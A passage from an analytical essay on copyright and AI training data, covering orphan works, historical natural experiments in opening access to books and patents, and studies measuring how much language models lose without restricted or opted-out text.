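Stratton asked for permission on behalf of a library, and a company that could pay would probably get more permissions than the first row shows. A large developer could afford the searches, which would cost less than a seventh of Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. But it could not make offers to the owners of the other 310,000 books, because it could not find them.

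Better software would shorten searches much more than it would change their results, because it cannot identify an owner who is not on record. Stratton also tested ARROW, a European system that checks library catalogues and rights databases automatically. It took less than five minutes a title, which would cut the work on a million books to about 40 person-years, and it reached the same final result as the manual search in 92% of cases.

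### What a licence rule would exclude from training

A rule that required a licence for every work would keep orphan works out of training data, however much developers were willing to pay. It would probably exclude a larger share of the web than of books. Half of Stratton's orphan works were self-published, as most of the web is, and web pages have no library catalogue. Many people write under usernames and abandon their accounts. If a 25-year-old wrote a blog post in 2005 and lives to 75, the post stays in copyright until 2125. Some platforms' terms allow them to license what their users wrote, so developers could still license posts from those platforms that remain in business, but not posts on abandoned personal sites.

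Peukert expects licensing markets to produce fragmented and less representative data, especially if developers deal with only a few large rightsholders. The absence of orphan works would add to that bias. A licensed corpus would have plenty of recent commercial publishing and books old enough to be out of copyright, but much less of the amateur and small-press writing of the twentieth century.

Some developers would presumably use orphan works anyway, since a missing owner is unlikely to sue. Libraries have mostly not taken that risk, and the Berkeley project found that they greatly overestimate it, judging by the experience of institutions that went ahead. An AI company has more to lose than a library, and American class actions let a few known authors sue on behalf of many who never come forward.

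Under an opt-out rule, works whose owners can't be found stay available because those owners won't object. The exception is when somebody else opts the work out. If a hosting company blocks AI crawlers by default, as Shoptet and Cloudflare have begun to do, an abandoned site may stay opted out indefinitely because nobody is left to change the setting.

A statutory licence would keep orphan works available, but a public body would hold money for owners it can't find. An extended collective licence would keep orphan books and journalism available, because societies already represent many authors in those fields. No society represents the people who write forum answers and product reviews, so for most of the web there is no collective licence to extend.

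In the United States, much depends on how courts classify training. The Berkeley project cites the law professor Matthew Sag, who argues that text mining has no orphan works problem, because copyright protects an author's expression and a computer that only analyses the text doesn't pass that expression on to anyone. This description fits Google's search index well, but it fits a chatbot less well, because a chatbot writes text of its own and can sometimes reproduce what it learned. If courts accept the argument for generative models, developers can train on orphan works without looking for the owners. If courts reject it and require licences, American developers will face the same problem as the libraries, with far more works to clear.

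## What happened when access to earlier works was opened up?

Governments designed the orphan works schemes to open up archives, but hardly anybody used them. Other openings had more effect. Several times since 1918, a war, an antitrust case or a publisher's failure to renew its copyrights made a large body of protected work available all at once. These events are useful to researchers because copyright laws normally change when somebody lobbies for it, as with the 1998 US law that lengthened copyright, nicknamed the Mickey Mouse Protection Act (Biasi and Moser 2018, *Effects of Copyrights on Science*). Owners lobby hardest over works that still make money, so the works such a law affects are already unusual.

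### Cheaper copies of German science books

In 1942 the US government seized the American copyrights in German science books and began to license publishers to reprint them. Each licence lasted six months, after which the government could license the same book again, so no publisher had a lasting monopoly. The reprints were exact copies and cost 25% less on average than the originals, which had sold for about $43. Biasi and Moser put the original price at $1,360 in 2016 terms, adjusting for wage growth.

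Biasi and Moser then counted how often later authors cited the chemistry and mathematics books in the programme. According to the NBER's *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (2018), they followed 283 books from 1920 to 1970. After 1942, citations from authors writing in English, most of whom worked in the United States, rose by 80% more than citations to the same books from authors writing in other languages. But English-language science may have been growing anyway, so they also looked at Swiss books. Swiss scientists were leaders in both fields and wrote mostly in German, but Switzerland's neutrality kept their books out of the programme.

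Combining the two comparisons gives an increase of 67%. The American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021) reports the same result as 0.202 extra citations per book per year, or about one every five years. The percentage is large partly because the books had few citations to begin with. The comparison group is small, with 39 Swiss books matched to 214 German ones.

Biasi and Moser estimate that each 10% cut in price was associated with 38% to 46% more citations. At that rate, a 25% cut should have roughly doubled citations, well above the 67% increase they measured. The price estimates are therefore better evidence that price affected citations than of how large the effect was.

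Libraries seem to explain most of the effect. The reprints reached a wide range of American libraries, while Biasi and Moser found that comparable Swiss books stayed mostly in two rich ones, at Yale and Chicago. Citations rose most among scientists close to a library that held a reprint, and patents that used knowledge from the books rose by 15%. Cheaper books helped mathematicians much more than chemists, who also need laboratories. Lending cards show that scientists did not start using the books until around 1946, four years after the programme began, and that first loans peaked around 1955.

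### Free to read, but not free to copy

The digitisation of the magazine *Baseball Digest* shows what copyright does when access is already free. The wartime programme can't show this, because it made books cheaper by suspending the copyright owners' rights. In December 2008 Google Books put every back issue of the magazine online, free to read, with the publisher's consent. Anyone could copy the issues from before 1964, because the publisher had never renewed their copyright. Later issues were just as easy to read but were still in copyright.

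*Does Copyright Affect Reuse?* (Nagaraj, 2017) counts how often Wikipedia cited *Baseball Digest* between 2004 and 2012, grouping the citations by the year the issue was published. Wikipedia hardly cited the magazine before Google scanned it in 2008. By 2012, public-domain issues averaged 21 citations per publication year, and copyrighted issues averaged 10. Issues from 1963, the last year in the public domain, gained about 51 citations after 2008, while issues from 1964, which were still copyrighted, gained about 17.

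Nagaraj writes in the abstract that copyright reduced citations "by up to 135%", but citations can't fall by more than 100%. The figure is the extra gain in citations to public-domain issues (5.6) divided by the average for all issues over the whole period (4.2). Nagaraj's more cautious estimate, calculated on a logarithmic scale, is a gain of about 32%.

Almost all of the difference comes from photographs. By 2012, Wikipedia had cited an average of ten images from each year of public-domain issues and almost none from the copyrighted ones. Text citations were nearly equal, at 11.0 and 10.2. Copyright doesn't protect facts, so an editor can restate what a copyrighted article says, but reusing a photograph means copying it. For text, being able to read the magazine mattered far more than having the right to copy it, which fits the contrast between Celera's restricted database and gene patents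 that anyone could read.

The benefit went mainly to pages about lesser-known players, since Wikipedia's editors already had plenty of material on the stars. Pages about players who started their careers before 1964 also gained about 20% more traffic. However, Nagaraj had too little traffic data from before the scanning to check whether these pages and those about later players had been following similar trends. The effect on citations became clear only around 2011, after some of Wikipedia's most active editors learned that the old issues were free to use.

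### Patents without the know-how

During the First World War the US government confiscated more than 4,500 chemical patents from German and other enemy owners. From 1919 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to any American firm that applied, at below-market rates. It collected nearly $700,000 in royalties, so the arrangement resembled a statutory licence, except that the fees did not go to the inventors.

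Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, compared 336 narrow categories of chemistry in which American firms had licensed at least one of these patents with about 6,900 in which they had licensed none. After the war, patents by American inventors rose about 20% more in the licensed categories. Patents by French inventors, who couldn't take out licences, showed no such rise in the same categories, so a general boom in those fields is an unlikely explanation.

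When Moser and Voena included only each patent's main category, the increase shrank to 8% and was no longer statistically significant. Firms chose which patents to license and tended to pick fields in which Americans were weak. Moser and Voena's checks suggest that this made the effect look smaller than it was.

American firms needed years to turn the licences into inventions of their own. The increase first became clear in patents granted in 1927 and reached its full size in 1931. Patents took about three years to grant, so inventors were applying for them from roughly 1924 and in full numbers from 1929.

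The delay was partly because the patents left a lot out. The German company BASF had described the equipment, temperatures and pressures for making ammonia in detail but was vague about the catalysts. The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's machinery as well as its patents and still couldn't make its 63 drugs, because the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors. DuPont's first batches of indigo, a blue dye, came out green.

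DuPont's records suggest that firms learned mainly by making the products themselves. In categories where DuPont held a licence, its patenting rose about four times as much as in categories where only other firms held one. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison, because DuPont may have picked licences that suited research it already planned.

### Who did the new work

The next large opening of patents came in 1956, when the Bell System, which dominated American telephony, settled a government antitrust lawsuit by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties, including those unrelated to telephones. Comparing Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other owners, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* that follow-on innovation rose by 17%, mainly because of young and small companies.

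In the version published in 2020, Watzinger and colleagues report that the increase lasted, but only outside telecommunications. The lawsuit had accused Bell of shutting rivals out of the market for telephone equipment. After the settlement, Bell still made its own equipment and ran the network, so a rival with free patents probably had few customers. Free access to earlier work did little where the dominant firm controlled something else that newcomers needed.

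Academic researchers also benefited when access was opened up. They had more trouble getting physical materials from other laboratories than they had with patents. In the late 1990s, the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that made certain genetically engineered mice easier for academics to get. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) compared research that built on these mice with research that built on engineered mice that the agreements did not cover. Follow-on research using the covered mice increased significantly, mostly because scientists explored a wider range of questions, and some of it came from researchers new to the mice.

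| What opened | Comparison group | Change in follow-on work | Where the gains were concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| German science books, 1942 | Swiss books, and authors writing in other languages | 67% more citations in English | Scientists near less affluent libraries |
| *Baseball Digest* before 1964, online in 2008 | Issues from 1964 onwards | 32% more Wikipedia citations on the cautious estimate | Photographs, and pages on lesser-known players |
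| German chemical patents, 1919 | Categories without a licensed patent | About 20% more American patents | Probably firms that held licences |
| Bell patents, 1956 | Matched patents from other owners | 17% more follow-on innovation | Young and small companies outside telecommunications |
| Engineered mice, late 1990s | Mice outside the agreements | A significant increase | Researchers new to the mice, and new lines of research |

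The people who benefited were mostly those who had little access under the old rules. Rich libraries already had the German books, and famous players already had good Wikipedia pages. Opening access brought in new people and topics.

The table probably overstates how much total research increased, because some scientists and inventors will have switched to the opened works from similar ones that stayed closed, as some did when courts struck down patents. However, some benefits will also have spread to the comparison groups, which would make the estimated effects too low. Moser and Voena think this happened in chemistry, where their categories were very narrow.

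### Does closing access undo the gains?

Several of these cases suggest that people keep some of what they gained from access after it ends, so closing works again may not simply reverse the effect of opening them. Opening the German books raised citations by 67%. Closing them would cut citations by 40% (from 167 back to 100) only if people lost everything they had gained as soon as access ended.

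American patents lasted 17 years at the time, so nearly all the confiscated ones would have expired by about 1935. The licences gave nobody a legal advantage after that, yet American inventors kept patenting more in the licensed categories until at least 1939, when the data end. By then the firms had trained chemists and working laboratories, which they kept after the patents expired. The reprinted books also stayed on library shelves, and scientists were still borrowing some of them for the first time in the 1950s.

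Closing access can also have lasting effects, as it did for research on Celera's genes. Celera restricted its data when that research was just beginning, whereas the American chemical firms had a decade to learn before the patents expired. This suggests that restrictions do more harm to people who haven't started yet than to those who already have skills and materials.

People can also stop using a work much faster than they can learn to build on it. Hip-hop producers cut back on samples within two or three years of the first big legal threats. The gains from the *Baseball Digest* issues took about two years to appear, and those from the chemical patents took a decade to reach their full size.

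AI developers have had open access for a long time. They have stored old crawls, trained engineers, and built models that can write and grade new training text. They would keep all of these under a strict rule unless it also covered existing datasets and models. Their early losses should therefore be smaller than the gains these studies found when access opened, while companies founded after the rule would be affected more. This difference between opening and closing access is an inference from how long the gains lasted, since none of the studies observed the same works opening and then closing again.

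### What opening costs the people who create

The case for restricting access is that creators need to earn money, and Italian opera provides good evidence for it. When Napoleon brought French law to parts of Italy, composers there gained copyright, while those in other Italian states still had none. Giorcelli and Moser (2020), cited by Peukert, found that the number and quality of new operas rose substantially in the places that gained copyright. Because Napoleon imposed the law, lobbying by successful composers can't explain the result.

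Lengthening an existing copyright has done much less. Peukert summarises studies of the British act of 1814 and the American act of 1998, which both extended copyright terms and were followed by higher prices. One study found that the extension made books less available and cost readers more than it earned rightsholders. Another found that extending terms beyond their current length has a negligible effect on creation.

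The first years of copyright are worth much more to an author than the last. Suppose a book earns $100 every year and its author discounts future income at 5% a year. On publication day, n years of royalties are then worth 2,000 × (1 − 1.05⁻ⁿ) dollars. An author who writes the book at 35 and dies at 75 would get 90 years of copyright under the rules before the 1998 act and 110 years under the act.

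| Length of copyright | Value of the royalties at publication |
|---|---|
| None | $0 |
| 14 years | $990 |
| 90 years | $1,975 |
| 110 years | $1,991 |

The extra 20 years of copyright add less than 1%. Most books earn far more in their first years than later, so the true gain is even smaller. Without copyright, an author might still earn something by selling the book before rivals copy it, but would earn much less than with 14 years of protection.

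The openings don't seem to have discouraged creators much. Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice. In the chemical fields that Moser and Voena studied, German inventors received 259 American patents in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that American licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany. But Moser and Voena point out that the licensing was a one-off response to an emergency. Inventors who expect a government to confiscate their patents every few years might behave differently, and a permanent rule on AI training would shape what authors expect from every future work.

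Free use for AI training lies somewhere between these cases. Authors would have more protection than they did in Italy before Napoleon, because they could still stop others from selling copies of their books. Whether free use would discourage them from writing depends largely on whether readers use models instead of reading their books. If readers don't, a right to charge for training would add little to the incentive to write.

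### Do opened works resemble training data?

The opened works were scarce, and people wanted particular ones. American firms licensed only 727 of the 4,500 or so confiscated patents, about one in six. A mathematician who needed a certain German book couldn't replace it with other books, whereas a model developer can do without almost any single document. Peukert adds that evidence from a variety of settings shows decreasing returns to data, so each further batch of similar material improves performance less than the one before. A 67% increase in citations to an opened book is therefore almost no help in estimating how much a model would improve if its developer could train on that book.

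The baseball study is a better guide because it indicates which kinds of material are hard to replace. Copyright nearly stopped the reuse of photographs but made no measurable difference to the reuse of text, because editors could restate the facts. Similarly, when a news publisher blocks crawlers, the facts in its reports often still reach a training corpus through forum posts, encyclopaedia entries and other articles. Photographs and recordings can't be restated in this way, so limits on training data should harm image and music models more than language models. The harm to language models should be greatest on subjects that few people write about elsewhere, such as local news or specialist manuals. This is an inference, and it concerns the facts a model can provide more than how well it writes.

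The difference between mathematics and chemistry also applies to AI. Cheaper books helped most where researchers needed little else, and training a large model from scratch needs a lot of expensive computing, so opening an archive would probably not create many new rivals to the biggest developers. It would do more for teams that fine-tune, which means training an existing model further on a small, carefully chosen dataset. Peukert notes that a fine-tuned model can match or beat much larger general models on specific tasks at a fraction of the cost. A hospital or small company that adapts an open model to its own field is in much the same position as a mathematician at a less affluent university in 1946, and it would also lose the most if the archive closed.

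AI developers should benefit from newly opened works sooner than DuPont did. Training a model doesn't require the know-how that BASF left out of its patents, so a developer could use a new archive in its next training run and see the result within months. Changes in who builds models would probably take longer, because in most of these cases it took newcomers two to ten years to hear about the material, get hold of it and learn to use it.

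## How much capability do models lose without restricted data?

The most direct evidence comes from developers who trained the same model with and without restricted text. Small general-purpose models do about as well when developers respect every crawler opt-out as when they ignore them. Models lose more when the training data is missing a whole subject or includes only openly licensed text. Most of the tests used models with 1 to 7 billion weights, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the results are better evidence of which text matters than of how much a leading model would lose.

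### Obeying every opt-out

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured what they call the data compliance gap, the difference in performance between two models that differ only in whether their training text includes sites that opted out. They started with FineWeb-Edu, the educational web collection, and removed every document whose site refused AI crawlers in its robots.txt file as of January 2025, including sites that had allowed crawling when Common Crawl visited. The filtered corpus had 8% fewer tokens.

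They then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on 100 billion tokens from each version and gave both models ten standard tests of knowledge and common sense. The compliant model averaged 42.8 and the unfiltered one 42.5. The compliant model's lead comes entirely from WinoGrande, a two-choice test on which guessing scores 50, where it got 57.5 and the unfiltered model got 52.2. On the other nine tests, the unfiltered model averaged 41.4 and the compliant one 41.1. Both differences in the averages are too small to mean much, so the results still support the finding of roughly no gap in general knowledge.

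Fan and colleagues also removed 1,158 news publishers from the compliant corpus, whether or not they had opted out, which cut about 4% of its tokens. The average score was 42.6. Scores did not fall even on questions about political claims or facts that had changed over time, where news should help most. This is probably because other sites republish or retell the news, as Wikipedia's editors did with articles in *Baseball Digest*. After filtering, 0.267% of documents still shared a long passage with a *New York Times* article, down from 0.354%.

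The compliant model was worse than the unfiltered model at answering questions based on tables and lists, and at spotting false claims written to mislead it. On a four-option quiz about *New York Times* articles, it scored 27.5% and the unfiltered model scored 28.9%. Guessing would score 25%. The compliant model also reproduced less of the newspaper's text word for word, which a publisher would consider a benefit.

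The experiment could understate the loss in capability for two reasons. Both models read 100 billion tokens, much less than either corpus contained, so the comparison measures the effect of a different mix of text but not the effect of having too little text. Both models were also weak, scoring 32.0 on MMLU, a four-option exam covering dozens of academic subjects, where guessing would score about 25. Fan and colleagues say they could not reliably test scientific reasoning at this size.

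Opt-outs haven't stopped developers from building larger models on compliant text. *Apertus* (2025), a paper on a multilingual open model, applied current crawler blocks retroactively to FineWeb and its multilingual successor, removing more tokens in English than in other languages.

### Losing a subject

Fan and colleagues found the clearest gap in medicine. They took a compliant model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens and trained it on 100 billion more, with or without the medical sites that had opted out, such as WebMD, Healthline and the *JAMA* network. Including those sites raised the model's score on PubMedQA, a test built from biomedical papers, from 61.4 to 63.0, and its score on a set of public health and science questions from 44.5 to 46.9. Adding back news sites, or mathematics and science sites, made no consistent difference.

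The amount of text may explain part of this. The nine medical sites held about 10 billion tokens, while the ten news sites held 1 billion and the six mathematics and science sites 1.4 billion. The gap is also only about two points, and an earlier run with a model trained on far less text showed no gain on PubMedQA.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested whether developers could prevent a model from learning dangerous knowledge, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They used software to find and remove medical text from FineWeb-Edu, then trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights on the rest. When they removed whole medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computing power. When they removed individual medical words and phrases wherever they occurred,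 it matched an unfiltered model trained with only about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. The filtered models did no better than chance on medical licensing questions, and Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in other subjects.

An opt-out rule would never remove a subject so thoroughly, since plenty of medical writing is openly licensed or comes from sites that don't object. The study's more useful finding is that the damage grew as the models got larger. If the same is true of partial losses, the two-point gap that Fan and colleagues measured would be wider in a commercial model.

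### Using only openly licensed text

The closest thing to a test of a strict licence rule is an experiment that uses only public-domain works and works whose owners have already given everyone permission. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) assembled eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including research papers, court opinions, patents, old books, forum answers and computer code. Filtering left 1.8 terabytes, or about 460 billion tokens at the bytes-per-token ratio their figures imply. That is less than 8% of the *Olmo 3* training mix.

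"The Common Pile v0.1" compares two models of 7 billion weights, both called Comma, with models of the same size trained on the same number of tokens. The right-hand column is recalculated from the paper's published scores, leaving out the two coding tests.

| Model | Tokens read | Average of 11 tests | Average without coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, openly licensed text | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
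| Llama 1, unlicensed text | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| Comma, openly licensed text | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
| Llama 2, unlicensed text | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, unlicensed text | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma matched Meta's 2023 Llama models overall, but its lead came from coding, and it was 1.0 to 1.5 points behind on everything else. It did well on academic knowledge but badly on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, where it scored 62.6 after training on a trillion tokens, compared with 76.2 for Llama 1. Kandpal and colleagues point out that HellaSwag scores depend on text such as personal blogs and writing about hobbies and sports, which their corpus barely covers. A licence rule would exclude these works first because of the cost of clearing the rights.

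Qwen3, a newer Chinese model, performs much better. But it was trained on 18 to 36 times as much text and benefited from two more years of research, so the difference is weak evidence of how licensing affects performance.

Controlled comparisons give a clearer answer. Kandpal and colleagues trained identical small models on 28 billion tokens from each of several corpora. The model trained on their own corpus scored 40.8, and the one trained on FineWeb, an unlicensed web collection, scored 43.7. Models trained on the three earlier openly licensed corpora scored between 36.2 and 37.6. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version with 300 billion tokens and 1.7 billion weights.

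| Corpus | Licensing | Average accuracy on 11 tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mixed or unspecified | 57% |
| MixtureVitae | Mostly permissive, with synthetic text | 56% |
| Comma's corpus | Open | 50% |
| Common Corpus (English part) | Open | 47% |

Using only human-written open text therefore lowered scores by about 3 points in the smaller experiment and 7 in the larger one. The two experiments used different tests and web corpora, so this doesn't prove that the loss grows with scale, though Nezhurina and colleagues found that the gaps between most corpora widened as models grew.

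Developers working in languages other than English have less open text. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens in German, about a third of what Kandpal and colleagues kept after filtering.

### Do books and newspapers help?

In late 2023 Norwegian rightsholders demanded compensation for the use of their works in AI, and the government asked the National Library to find out how much the works improved a model's performance. The library had already digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the country's newspapers. In the resulting study, *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*, de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models with 7 billion weights each and scored them on nine skills in Norwegian, such as translation, summarising and reading comprehension. Each skill counts for up to 100 points, so the maximum score is 900.

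| Training text | Total score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Base corpus, without restricted books or newspapers | 414.0 | |
| Base, then fiction | 408.2 | −1.4% |
| Base, then all books | 427.3 | +3.2% |
| Base, then newspapers | 440.4 | +6.4% |
| Extended corpus, with everything | 441.8 | +6.7% |
| Base, starting from the weights of Mistral 7B | 480.3 | |
| Extended, starting from the weights of Mistral 7B | 483.0 | +0.6% |

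Newspapers seem to have helped far more than books, but almost all of the gain came from two skills, knowledge of the Norwegian language (up by 20 points) and translation (up by 11). Across the other seven skills, the model with newspapers scored about 5 points lower than the base model. It had also trained for 10,000 more steps. De la Rosa and colleagues did not train a comparison model for the same extra steps on ordinary text, so some of the gain may come from the extra training.

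The comparison between the base and extended corpora has a different weakness. The extended corpus had 42 billion more words, but about 15 billion of those were unrestricted text that the team added to keep the balance of languages the same. The 6.7% gain therefore combines the effects of the restricted works and the extra web text, Wikipedia and code.

Fiction still has some use as training data despite its poor results, since models trained on it wrote more varied text. De la Rosa and colleagues say that better tests of creative writing are needed to determine what fiction contributes.

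The gap shrank from 28 points to under 3 when the team started from the weights of Mistral 7B, a French company's model trained mostly on English. There are two possible explanations, and the study can't distinguish between them. One is diminishing returns, since Mistral had already been trained on a great deal of text. If so, restricted text is replaceable once a model has been trained on enough text of any kind. The other is that Mistral's undisclosed training data already included similar copyrighted works. In that case, both models in the comparison had been trained on restricted text, and the experiment provides little evidence about how models would perform without it.

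When the results came out, some rightsholders objected even to the release of the base model, which had been trained on newspapers that the library had thought it could share. The team removed about a billion words from the training data and trained replacement models, which performed about as well.

### Pirated books in commercial models

Outsiders can't retrain a large developer's models, but they can look for traces of particular works in them. Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, looked for traces of Books3, a collection of roughly 196,000 pirated books that a programmer assembled for AI training. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta on 12,916 books, of which 6,349 were in Books3. For each book, they took up to 100 short passages, hid a name in each, and scored how often the model supplied it.

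A simple comparison of books inside and outside Books3 could mislead because those inside may be better known. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on the year of publication. The pirate library behind Books3 was most active in the 2010s, so a book from 2018 is much more likely to be in the dataset than one from 2022, for reasons unrelated to its quality. This is a reasonable natural experiment, though newer books have also had less time to attract reviews and quotations that a model could learn from instead. Controlling for popularity didn't change the results much.

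Including a book in Books3 raised the share of names that models got right by 23% for GPT-3.5 and 21% for GPT-4o. The increase was 7% to 9% for Claude, Gemini and a Llama model with 70 billion weights, and there was none for a Llama model with 8 billion. The GPT models got only 11% or 12% of names right on average, so their gain was two or three percentage points. The gain was larger for obscure books, which have fewer summaries and reviews elsewhere.

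In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag objects to calling this score "performance". Other researchers had already used the same test to detect memorisation, and filling in a name from a novel is very different from translating, summarising or following instructions. Sag thinks the score reveals "almost nothing" about general ability. Jia and Nagaraj describe the test as narrow, but their abstract uses the broader word "performance".

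Sag is right about what the 21% to 23% figures mean, and they don't measure how much capability models would lose if pirated books were banned. The study still shows that models learn less about a work when it is missing from the training data and little else there describes it, which fits the results on medicine. The effect was absent in the smallest model, which suggests that experiments with small models will miss some of what large models learn from individual sources.

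### What a scaling law predicts

Most of these experiments kept the number of tokens fixed, so they don't measure the effect of having less text. A scaling law can estimate it. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind trained hundreds of language models and fitted a formula, now known as the Chinchilla law, to their loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

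N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens the model reads. The 1.69 stands for the part of language that no model can predict. The data term, 410.7 / D^0.28, shrinks slowly as the corpus grows. If a developer loses 8% of its tokens, the term rises by 2.4% (0.92^−0.28 = 1.024). If it loses half, the term rises by 21% (0.5^−0.28 = 1.21).

This can be converted into computing power for a developer with 5.93 trillion tokens, like the *Olmo 3* team, and a model of 70 billion weights, which is close to the most efficient size for that much text under the formula. The data term is 0.109 and the size term is 0.083. If some of the text becomes unavailable, the developer can get back to the original loss by training a bigger model on the rest. The computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, and the computing power needed to run the finished model is proportional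 to N. The last column assumes that the developer's effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, quadruples every year.

| Tokens lost | Rise in the data term | Size of model needed | Extra training compute | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2.4% | 1.1 times | 1% | About 2 days |
| 20% | 6.4% | 1.3 times | 4% | About 9 days |
| 50% | 21% | 2.6 times | 31% | About 10 weeks |
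| 92% | 105% | No size is enough | – | – |

Developers can make up for the first three losses with little extra training compute, because training a larger model on less text uses about the same computing power. However, the larger model is 1.3 or 2.6 times as expensive to run. If effective computing power only doubled each year, the delays would be twice as long.

The last row shows the share of data that a developer would lose by switching from the *Olmo 3* mix to the filtered Common Pile. That loss would raise the data term by 0.114, more than the entire size term, so even an infinitely large model couldn't make up for it. Under these assumptions, no increase in model size can make up for losing more than about 87% of the data. A compliant developer today loses far less than that, but a strict licence rule without any collective licensing could well remove more.

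These figures are illustrative and don't directly show what a user would notice. One major reason is that they measure loss rather than capability, and a 1% change in loss can matter a lot for one task and not at all for another.

### What the law leaves out

The formula assumes that a developer trains on each document once, but developers short of text reuse it. Comma's first training run went through many of its best sources six times. For the second run, Kandpal and colleagues repeated the same mixture, so the model trained on some sources up to 16 times, and its average still rose from 54.7 to 57.4. They expect that fewer repeats and a better mix would have raised it more. The bottom row of the table is therefore too pessimistic, although each repetition helps less than the one before.

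Synthetic text is the other obvious substitute. MixtureVitae, which nearly matched FineWeb-Edu in the comparison by Nezhurina and colleagues, replaces much of the usual web text with mathematics, code, reasoning exercises and instructions, many of them generated by software. *MixtureVitae* (2025), the paper that introduced it, reports that it beat every other permissively licensed corpus on average and that its lead grew with model size. Nezhurina and colleagues trace the near-tie with FineWeb-Edu to two of the eleven tests, MMLU and a common-sense quiz, on which models do better if they are familiar with questions and instructions. FineWeb-Edu led 64% to 59% on the other nine. Synthetic exercises seem to replace only some of what restricted text provides, much as re-recorded guitar parts only partly replaced samples for Hank Shocklee.

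Synthetic text also raises a legal problem. If the model that writes it learned from restricted works, those works still contribute indirectly to any model trained on the synthetic text. Kandpal and colleagues left out all such text because nobody has established whether the people who generate it can freely license it. If a rule also restricted the outputs of existing models, developers would lose this substitute. Otherwise, synthetic text would become much more valuable to whoever already owns a strong model.

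The Chinchilla law also covers only the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, often with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. Reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics exercises and programming tasks, and needs little prose. The Norwegian project gives weak evidence that later training narrows the gap. After de la Rosa and colleagues trained the models on fewer than 5,000 written instructions, the extended model's lead over the base model fell from 28 points to 13.

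Instruction tuning is not reinforcement learning, however, and Fan, Kandpal, Nezhurina and their colleagues all tested models trained without it. Restrictions probably matter least for skills a model can practise by trial and error, such as algebra, and most for facts it has to read somewhere, such as the side effects of a drug.

Finally, the formula wrongly treats every token as equally useful. Nezhurina and colleagues found that giving the same model 1 trillion tokens of FineWeb-Edu instead of 300 billion raised its average from 57% to 60%, while 1 trillion tokens of Nemotron-CC-HQ, a corpus from Nvidia, produced 67%. Switching to the better corpus therefore raised the average more than twice as much as tripling the quantity did. Since reputable news and medical sites refuse crawlers far more often than the average site, losing 8% of tokens to these refusals could do more damage than losing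 a random 8%. In the direct test, though, the loss did almost no damage to general knowledge, and better filtering could plausibly make up for the rest.

In the same comparison, MixtureVitae was near the bottom of the ranking when the models had 130 million weights but close to FineWeb-Edu when they had 1.7 billion. Small experiments may therefore understate or overstate how much a restriction would harm larger models.

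### Code, images and music

A licence requirement should reduce coding ability least, because programmers have published so much code under open licences. After training on a trillion tokens, Comma solved 36.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, while Llama 1 solved 19.9%. Comma's lead partly reflects the large share of code in its corpus, but it does show that open code is good enough to learn from. Even so, after filtering, Kandpal and colleagues kept only 260 gigabytes of the 4.8 terabytes of openly licensed code they started with.

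The supply of open images is much smaller relative to the web than the supply of open text. Kandpal and colleagues cite CommonCanvas, a collection of about 70 million Creative Commons images for training image generators, or roughly one for every 180 links in CommonPool. Returns to data diminish for images too, so this ratio doesn't show how much worse a model would be, but there is less room to substitute open data for restricted data than there is with text. Music is probably the most vulnerable of the three to restrictions, since nobody can paraphrase a recording. The experiments on text can't measure these losses.

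### Faster progress while sites closed

The trend in the best models' scores offers a rough check on how much capability data restrictions take away. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 beat that trend with a record of 174, five points above the previous best. Meanwhile, a growing number of sites, including many reputable news outlets, were refusing AI crawlers.

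This rules out the strongest prediction, that opt-outs would bring progress to a halt. It doesn't measure how much they slowed progress, because nobody knows how high the index would have gone if every site had stayed open. Over the same period, developers bought more chips, improved their algorithms, relied more on reinforcement learning, signed licences with publishers, and kept the crawls they had made before the sites closed. The scaling law predicts that losing half of all tokens would delay progress by ten weeks. At 14 points a year, that is less than 3 points, and one ordinary release can move the index by more than that.

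A better test would compare subjects. If opt-outs reduce capability, models should have improved more slowly in fields whose main sources closed, such as medicine, than in fields whose sources stayed open, such as programming. The comparison would still need care, because programming is also the field in which models gain most from practice.

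## Would restrictions favour large AI developers over small ones?

Developers can make up for restricted text with more computing power, paid licences or crawls they stored years ago, and large companies have more of all three. There is little direct evidence on how copyright rules affect competition between large and small developers. The closest measurements are of the effects of the EU's privacy law, which made data more expensive from 2018, especially for small firms.

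### How a rule changes who can compete

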